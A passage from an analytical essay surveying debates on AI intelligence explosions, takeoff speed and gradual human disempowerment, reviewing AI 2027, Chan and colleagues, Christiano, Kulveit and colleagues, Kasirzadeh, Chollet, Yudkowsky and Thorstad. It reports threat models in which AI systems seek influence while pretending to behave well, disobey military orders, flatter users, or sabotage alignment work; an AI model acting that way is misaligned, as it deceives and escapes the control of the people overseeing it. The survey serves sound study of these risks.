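The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough for anyone to check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that, overall, measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

The scenario's individual predictions varied considerably in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability grew almost exactly on schedule by one calculation and at two-thirds of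 the predicted pace by another. The two results differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the 65 per cent figure depends on how they averaged the results. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they did not want those to dominate.

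A more serious limitation is that 2025 was easier to forecast, because Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts up to 2026 largely on extending existing trends. The disputed claim is that in 2027 AI research done by AI will begin to push progress above those trends, and a good score for 2025 is weak evidence for that. The most relevant grade, for how much AI speeds up software research, was poor. The two graders now think they overestimated this speedup from the start. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

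They also found the race closer than they had predicted, with perhaps zero to two months between the leading American companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld 2026) tells a version of the story in which two competitors are a month behind OpenBrain.

At 65 per cent of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would shift the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

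Those dates come from stretching the story, and the authors' own forecasts are later. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were further off. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A revision in July 2025 made the median in their model a year and a half later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* then reported a further update, which put AI that codes autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

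In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years after that. The expected start is now years later than it was, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence has hardly changed from the nine months in the story. A later start gives people more time to prepare, but no more time to react once the takeoff is under way.

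### The argument without the story

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for a runaway inside a company in general terms, without relying on the plot of *AI 2027*. The paper appeared in September 2026, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto; the economist Anton Korinek; and the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

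The names show that senior people inside the companies take the possibility seriously, but do not settle whether those people are right. Company researchers can see evidence that outsiders cannot, though their employers benefit when investors believe AI will soon be extremely powerful.

The paper is about an explosion driven by software alone, which would not have to wait for new chip factories. The mechanism has two parts:

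1. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce.
2. The larger workforce produces still better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues think this loop may differ from the older use of computers to design computers, because AI can replace people in a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one. They also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's AI companies had only a tenth of their researchers, so it is reasonable to expect a much larger workforce to speed it up. This is a fair argument for some speed-up, but it does not show how much, because the first few thousand researchers may matter far more than the next few million.

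After full automation, the AI workforce would grow even if efficiency improved no faster than it does today. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slower rate, the same money would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers after about two years, and at the faster rate after about eight months. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take somewhat longer. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

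Chan and colleagues then consider four frictions that push the other way:

- **Diminishing returns.** Each advance may be harder to find than the last, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. The authors think that this would probably not prevent an explosion, and on past estimates the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers need chips to test ideas and data to train on. The evidence on compute is mixed, and the need for new data differs greatly between fields.
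- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** A few jobs that only people can do might hold up everything else. In theory, sufficiently fast automation elsewhere could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which tasks would remain.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. There are possible ways round this, such as improving an existing model repeatedly, and no direct evidence of how far they would go.

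Only the first friction has a numerical estimate that favours an explosion, and the authors say this estimate rests on limited data and simplified models. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence. The same evidence also fits a future in which compute or slow experiments stop the loop early. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

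Chan and colleagues are also cautious about the consequences. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does at everything else. Even a generally superhuman system might not transform technology quickly, because laboratory work, supply chains and regulation would still take time. The researchers put no probability on an explosion, but they argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to prepare now, which could be true even if an explosion is fairly unlikely.

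### Twenty million researchers

The most striking number in the paper is the size of the workforce that one company could run. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The authors estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. So:

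10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million people working at human speed, or 400,000 copies working 50 times as fast. The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million people. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that future systems with expert ability will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If they need 100 times as much, the figure falls from 20 million to 200,000. That is still far more than any company's research staff, so the general point holds even if the original estimate is much too high. The calculation also leaves no capacity for paying customers.

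Quality is a bigger difficulty, because the token count comes from models that were not yet expert researchers, and their eight hours of output may have been worth much less than an expert's day. An expert system might need to think for much longer to do the job well. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many workers there are.

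The estimate of 20 million researchers also does not establish how fast research would go. *AI 2027* has a similar figure, 15 million researcher-equivalents, and forecasts only a fiftyfold speed-up from them. Someone who thinks experiments are a tighter constraint could accept the estimate of 20 million and expect a much smaller speed-up.

### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four others had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

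Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason was that it would make other dangers arrive sooner. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen worried that society would not be able to adapt in time.

Nearly all the researchers interviewed thought that AI could come to improve itself, though the paper counts one dissenter in one passage and two in another. But in 16 of the interviews the researcher expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, and 11 raised limits on computing power. Many thought that AI would learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose good ones, which is also the order of events in *AI 2027*.

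Many also expected the process to be hard to see from outside. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep their best research systems for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. A company with limited chips might gain more by using such a system than by selling access to it. Those who disagreed pointed out that companies need revenue and must satisfy investors.

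The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may well have been people who already thought the subject important. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which also funded the study. Another seven had published on related subjects. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model did some of the sorting.

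In the study, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Some academics said colleagues who raised the subject risked looking like cranks. Sceptics said companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

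## Catastrophe without an explosion

Even if the sceptics in Field and colleagues' interviews are right that AI will never speed up its own development enough to cause an explosion, it could still improve year by year and take over more of the work and decisions that people now handle. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that catastrophe is more likely to come this way than through a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

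### Christiano's two failures

Christiano's first failure can happen without any AI system seeking power. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. That method cannot help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning therefore improves persuasion faster than it improves judgement. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

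A police force might use AI to bring down complaints. At first the system might help officers catch burglars. As it gets better at meeting its target, it also starts hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. People notice and choose a better measure, and for a while such fixes work. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people, so they hand that job to AI as well, with its own measurable target. Christiano doesn't expect a single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength.

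The start of this story is familiar, since schools already teach to the test. It is harder to explain why the damage would become permanent. Societies have survived many bad targets because journalists, courts and voters could see what the targets missed. Christiano argues that human reasoning will lose to manipulation that machines have refined by trial and error. That might not happen if AI helps journalists as much as it helps the police force.

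In the second failure, some AI systems do seek influence. Training selects, from a huge number of possible behaviours, those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own ends will also score well, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Here, though, such systems are spread across many companies and public bodies, and none of them dominates. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Like Yudkowsky, he worries that influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to pretend.

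Occasional failures follow. For example, an automated company might disappear with its money. If people handle every small failure well, they may never see a medium-sized one frightening enough to justify expensive reforms. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then trigger such a failure. The first breakdowns put other systems in conditions that their training did not cover, and influence-seeking systems now gain more by taking what they can than by behaving well.

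Blackouts and market crashes also spread from one system to the next, but people can rebuild afterwards. If people lost control of AI, they would still face powerful systems that they could not get rid of. This loss of control could also happen quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order, the automated forces would not carry it out, and whatever the leaders tried next would fail for the same reason.

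### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without any coordinated power-seeking. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. People have explicit control through votes and consumer choices, but this dependence also protects them, even where nobody planned it. If AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly every role, that protection disappears even if every law stays the same.

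In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in business decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of this, in which people without jobs cannot afford to survive. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and it may exploit their weaknesses.

Competition between groups has also served as a safeguard against harmful culture, because groups whose beliefs made their members unproductive, or killed them, tended to lose out to others. Once machines do the producing, a harmful ideology could thrive without that penalty. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay critical of much of the paper, endorses this point.

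Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying, and a government funded by their taxes has less reason to restrain them. People who are used to AI making decisions may come to see human judgement as slow and unreliable. Kulveit and colleagues add that protecting one area of society shifts the burden to another. If citizens rely on the state to tax and regulate an automated economy, they depend much more on the state staying responsive to them.

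The drift could begin well before machines replace whole occupations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. These teams may win business if their work is cheaper, even if it fits human values less well.

Relying on AI is not in itself a loss of control, since a person who follows good advice may still be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar test to whole societies, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

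### Small harms and one large shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual decline that need not end in collapse, whereas the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes one that does. She calls the usual scenario "decisive" because a single abrupt event, caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

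In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into networks through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

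Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 10, and five separate harms each lower that limit by 1.5. The limit is now 2.5, so a shock of size 3, which the society would once have absorbed easily, causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh's claim is stronger, because she expects the harms to amplify one another, not just add up.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that shocks travel fast, but not that they cause permanent collapse. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and supplies. The scenario also includes events, such as simultaneous blackouts on three continents, that would be disasters in any society, even one that had never seen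 a fake video.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

A hypothetical democracy raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. A general strike that halved the $70 billion would cost the government 35 per cent of its revenue. The soldiers and police are also citizens, and might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Officials therefore have strong reasons to keep the public reasonably content, whatever they privately think of it.

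Companies begin to replace their staff with AI, first in offices and then in most other work. At this point voters could easily slow the process or secure a share of the profits, because they still supply most of the revenue and can strike. They might not, because prices are falling and each round of redundancies looks like a separate business decision. Ministers also worry that stricter rules would send the industry abroad.

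Twenty years later revenue has doubled to $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages and workers' spending. Most of the rest comes from taxes on a handful of AI companies. The same strike would now cost the government 2.5 per cent of its revenue. Parliament could still guarantee the public a share of the AI companies' income, but the people who need the guarantee have lost most of their bargaining power, and the government now depends on those companies for nearly all its revenue.

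Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of its citizens' labour. Such states often have worse government, which economists call the resource curse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse. *Position* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI output before they lose every incentive to do so.

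The comparison with oil states is imperfect. The tax paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens have received generous public services while having little say in government. This supports the argument about disempowerment better than poverty would, because it shows that people can live comfortably without political influence. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions that exist before the money arrives may outlast the incentives that helped to create them.

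Next the government automates its police and army, because rival countries are doing the same and machines keep its own people out of danger. Citizens could demand that a human officer approve every use of force. But an officer who approves thousands of recommendations a day cannot examine them closely, and in a crisis any delay looks dangerous. Once machines do the work, rulers no longer have to worry about soldiers who refuse orders.

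By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Many of their citizens would be redundant and angry, and hackers or hostile AI agents could attack from anywhere. Machines also lack the loyalty and sense of sacrifice that strong states rely on. Even if this prediction is right, citizens may not benefit much. Frightened rulers are often harsher, and the public does not necessarily regain control when a government loses control of its machines.

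In the last stage, ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, and other systems draft and carry them out. Elections still take place. A reforming party wins one and orders a change of course, but nobody in it can run the tax system or the power grid without AI, and the AI advisers warn, perhaps correctly, that the reforms would wreck the economy. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises an account of this trap by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), in which people hand over more work because they are less efficient than AI, lose their own abilities, and find it harder to resist. The public's loss of influence is permanent unless the new government can replace its advisers and rebuild human expertise without unacceptable harm.

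Christiano described this ending more bluntly on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. He compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than people. By then, he said, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" is an AI that does not want the change reversed. In the democracy example, though, nobody breaks the law to seize power, and the AI only has to be a cheap and competent replacement for human staff.

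### How fast a slow takeoff would be

The twenty years in that example may be too long. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slow takeoff, but his definition of "slow" still allows extraordinarily fast economic growth. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a normal rate for the world economy in recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. As the research group AI Impacts notes, Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years "moderate". He would therefore call many of Christiano's slow takeoffs moderate.

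Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy. AI would therefore have large effects earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because those effects would begin before the final breakthrough.

Even so, the economic warning might be short. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the figures run as follows:

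| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98 per cent over the first four years, so this economy is almost exactly on Christiano's dividing line. AI improves at the same steady rate throughout, but the growth figures alone would show nothing very strange until year 2 or 3. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly points out that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years.

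World output is also an imperfect guide to who holds power. AI could take over an army's decisions, or become most voters' main source of political advice, while the economy still grows at 3 per cent. People might permanently lose control before the first four-year doubling of output.

### Would people resist?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The citizens in these scenarios hardly ever organise, but people have often fought technologies that threatened their living. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and workers in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI.

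Jedlička expects something similar on a larger scale. Some people would defend the AI industry because their jobs or investments depended on it. Others would have lost their work to it, and many of them would be skilled professionals who are good at organising. Countries would also differ. The European Union's welfare and labour rules might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could control the use of AI more tightly than an American government could.

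These are good reasons to doubt a smooth worldwide slide, but weaker reasons to think that people would keep their influence. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Those workers at least had labour to withhold, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts little pressure on anyone. Resistance therefore has the best chance early, when the harm is least obvious. Serious unrest could also be the shock that tips a weakened society into collapse, as Kasirzadeh fears.

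*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about timing and recommends leaving most of the work until later. It argues that because the problem develops gradually, people will understand it much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond.

Waiting makes sense if the harm grows in step with the technology, but it may not. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which steady progress in AI can have either gradual or sudden effects. The human share of the work can shrink smoothly if companies mix people and machines, but if each company uses only one or the other, a small improvement can make machine production cheaper than human production and wipe out the human-only companies all at once. Losses of control in the military may be so subtle that nobody detects them until people have given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers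 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### AI that serves its users

It is hard to see how everybody would lose if AI systems faithfully served their users, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues in detail. People who own capital would still own it after wages disappeared, and truthful AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Human owners would have the money, so companies would have to produce what those owners wanted, including culture. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and each of them could ask a truthful AI whether current policies were leading to disaster.

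The essay concludes that extreme concentration of power is the likelier danger. Its guess is that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either concentrated power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The number comes from rough notes after a couple of days' thought, but the argument against the claim that all of humanity would lose control is strong. Still, in the imagined democracy, a few thousand owners and officials might keep real power while everyone else lost it, and most people would then be in much the same position as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

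Aligning each AI with its user also leaves a collective problem unsolved. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it the Phase 2 problem, because it begins after developers have solved alignment and prevented the worst misuse. Each company's AI may correctly advise it to automate before its rivals do, even though most people would be better off if all the companies waited. Better advice does not remove that pressure without a binding agreement between the companies, which AI might help them reach.

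The critical essay also describes a more convincing version of the threat, in which AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models. The products flatter users and sometimes pursue pointless aims when they can get away with it. Most customers prefer these products to truthful systems that bring bad news. People who insist on truthful AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. More and more resources go to activities that no human values.

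This scenario requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for years. It might not, according to the essay, because millions of fast AIs would be researching alignment in the meantime. If they were honest, they should make progress, and each success would make them more useful. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be deliberate power-seeking after all. But a technical solution helps only if people choose to use it, and in this scenario many prefer the flattery.

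### A theory that is hard to test

It takes a lot of trust to accept that control is slipping away too slowly for people to notice. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and more evidence like that from rentier states. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions how well institutions serve human interests now. The case in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on the answer, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI threatens the present fit between institutions and those interests. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, its later indifference is little evidence of AI's effect.

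Kasirzadeh responds to a similar complaint, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by calling for simulations and for monitoring of critical thresholds, but she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, almost any series of bad events could seem to support her hypothesis. The arms control paper also says researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

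The state example does yield a falsifiable prediction. As governments draw more of their revenue from AI and less from workers, they should become less responsive to voters, even where elections remain free. No country yet draws enough of its revenue from AI to test this. For now the theory rests on historical analogy and a plausible account of incentives, much as the case for an explosion did before AI could do any research.

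### Gradual loss before or after an explosion

None of these accounts requires an AI system to build its successor. Faster self-improvement would make each of them worse in a different way:

| Account | What AI must be able to do | How it ends | What faster self-improvement would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, measurable targets | Out-argue and manipulate unaided people | Slow loss of influence | Less time to repair bad targets |
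| *What failure looks like*, influence-seekers | Understand the world well enough to behave well for strategic reasons | Rapid breakdown, or a quiet loss of command | The failure could happen inside one AI company |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replace people in nearly every role | Slow loss of influence | Decades of job losses might take only a few years |
| Kasirzadeh | Cause serious harm in several areas, such as hacking and propaganda | Sudden collapse | New shocks could arrive before society recovered from the last |

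The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could still lead to an explosion. Its late stages assume AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and so presumably nearly full automation of AI research. They can stay gradual only if research gets harder quickly enough, if limited computing power or slow experiments hold it back, or if governments restrain it. Kasirzadeh's scenario and the early stages of Christiano's avoid this difficulty because they need much less capable AI.

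A gradual loss of human influence could also make an explosion harder to prevent. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would hesitate to stop their most dangerous project, and its officials might need those companies' systems to judge whether the project was dangerous. An AI that sought power would face fewer obstacles if it already ran the army and the tax office. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its power because officials have come to rely on its advice.

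The order could also be reversed. If an explosion produced superintelligence within a year, and the system did what its developers intended, human labour would quickly lose most of its value. The imagined democracy would then reach its second stage in two or three years instead of twenty. Its citizens would have escaped a machine takeover but would still have to keep their influence over a state that no longer needed them.

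Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect AI to cross some threshold. It could happen whether or not the explosion ever does. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. In the same way, governments and workers who expected superintelligence within a year might riot, seize data centres or go to war over a system that was still decades away.

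## The case that no runaway will happen

The panic that Jedlička describes requires only a widespread belief that an explosion is coming, and several writers think that belief is mistaken. They go further than Hanson, who mainly doubted that a single project would pull ahead, but they disagree about what would stop a runaway. Some of their arguments are about the nature of intelligence and others are about hospitals and factories, so the first kind might fail while the second still holds.

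### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published his objection in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quoted much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. The version he answered had "impossibility" in its title, but reposts such as the Lifeboat Foundation's use the milder title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

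Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that intelligence is specialised, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a person at being a person. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. He also argues that people depend on their culture. He says that children who grow up in the wild cannot later acquire language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little knowledge to work with. He adds that even the cleverest people alive today do not take over the world. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but thinks that one such AI could not build an AI superior to itself, just as one person could not build an AI superior to a human.

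Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI answers the theorem with a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace estimates the probability of heads on the next throw as:

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as one half before any throws and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It requires no prior knowledge of the coin, and its estimate can adjust to any bias. The rule gains nothing if the throws have no pattern, but the no-free-lunch theorem gives patternless worlds as much weight as the real one. In a world with regularities, some methods work on far more problems than others. People, for example, can work on the Moon even though human brains did not evolve for it.

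This answers the theorem well, but the argument about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky objects that it would also rule out the gap between chimpanzees and people, because both live on the same planet. He adds that the achievements of geniuses are weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because their brains were about as large and fast as anyone else's. His main evidence that one system can outdo a civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human players in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of the world's problems lack.

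Later AI systems have weakened both Chollet's position and Yudkowsky's. Chollet described the systems of 2017 as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, which is a poor description of a language model that writes code and answers medical questions. But language models learned largely from human writing, which fits Chollet's view that much of human intelligence lies in culture more than it fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI might surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go.

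### Steady progress and a growing workforce

Chollet also argues that self-improving processes are common and do not explode. Better robots help make better robots, for example, and investors reinvest their profits. He thinks science is probably the closest thing to a self-improving AI. By his account, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although the effort going into science grew exponentially. Researchers need ever longer training, and their fields become narrower.

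Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, so feedback need not produce linear growth. He broadly agrees about recent science, but blames badly run institutions and does not expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He gives little evidence for that explanation. Economic growth of a few per cent a year is also much slower than a runaway.

A better reply is that the history of science shows only how quickly research gets harder. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, the boost from each advance matters too. Suppose every advance takes 10 per cent more work than the last. If the number of human researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, they make one advance a year indefinitely, which is Chollet's straight line. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and its workforce grows only through its own advances. The first advance takes 12 months in every case:

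| Growth in the AI workforce from each advance | Time for the second advance | Time for the eleventh advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6 months | 19 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 11 months | 5 months |

With 20 per cent growth, the formula predicts infinitely many advances within 12 years, while with 5 per cent, progress keeps slowing down. The record of human science is compatible with every row, so it cannot show which row would describe automated research.

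The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that automation will raise the effective staff of each leading American AI company from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Human science has never grown nearly that fast, though the extra workers might achieve little if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky allowed for such waiting. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, which would still be extremely fast.

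Some people still defend Chollet's claim that the loop has been running for a long time. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says that efforts to have AI train and improve new systems have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, replies that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Both could be right if they are describing different stages of the loop.

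### Thorstad on the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it far exceeded ours. He considers such growth so unlikely at the outset that only strong evidence should persuade anyone, and he finds the evidence weak.

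Rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow partly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI does not remove this difficulty, because the easiest ideas have still been taken. This supports the table's assumption that each advance takes more work than the last, but it does not determine how fast the research workforce grows. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns concern what a fixed amount of research effort achieves, not how much effort AI could supply.

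He also argues that one bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. But research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Anyone who relies on bottlenecks to rule out an explosion therefore has to show that the limit on the speedup is low.

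Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while results have improved only linearly. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The chess result depends heavily on the scale used, because each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of coding task AI can complete, which has doubled repeatedly. However, developers were also using much more computing power, so the doublings alone do not show that AI was speeding up its own development.

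Thorstad is most persuasive about the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing's modest advantage in design ability helped to produce the computer. Thorstad objects that computing was then a new field, with most of its easy discoveries still to come. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might fall as intelligence rises, because computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research needed to keep chips improving at their usual rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, Thorstad notes, so the trend Bostrom relied on is evidence of rising recalcitrance, at least for hardware.

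These criticisms show that the older arguments do not establish that an explosion will happen. They make one improbable only for readers who share Thorstad's initial doubt. He also argues against a more extreme explosion than the one Chan and colleagues describe, which could stop well short of the superintelligence he has in mind.

Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later wording is easier to defend, though he still considers the hypothesis improbable. He made the change before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so it was not a response to them.

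### AI as a normal technology

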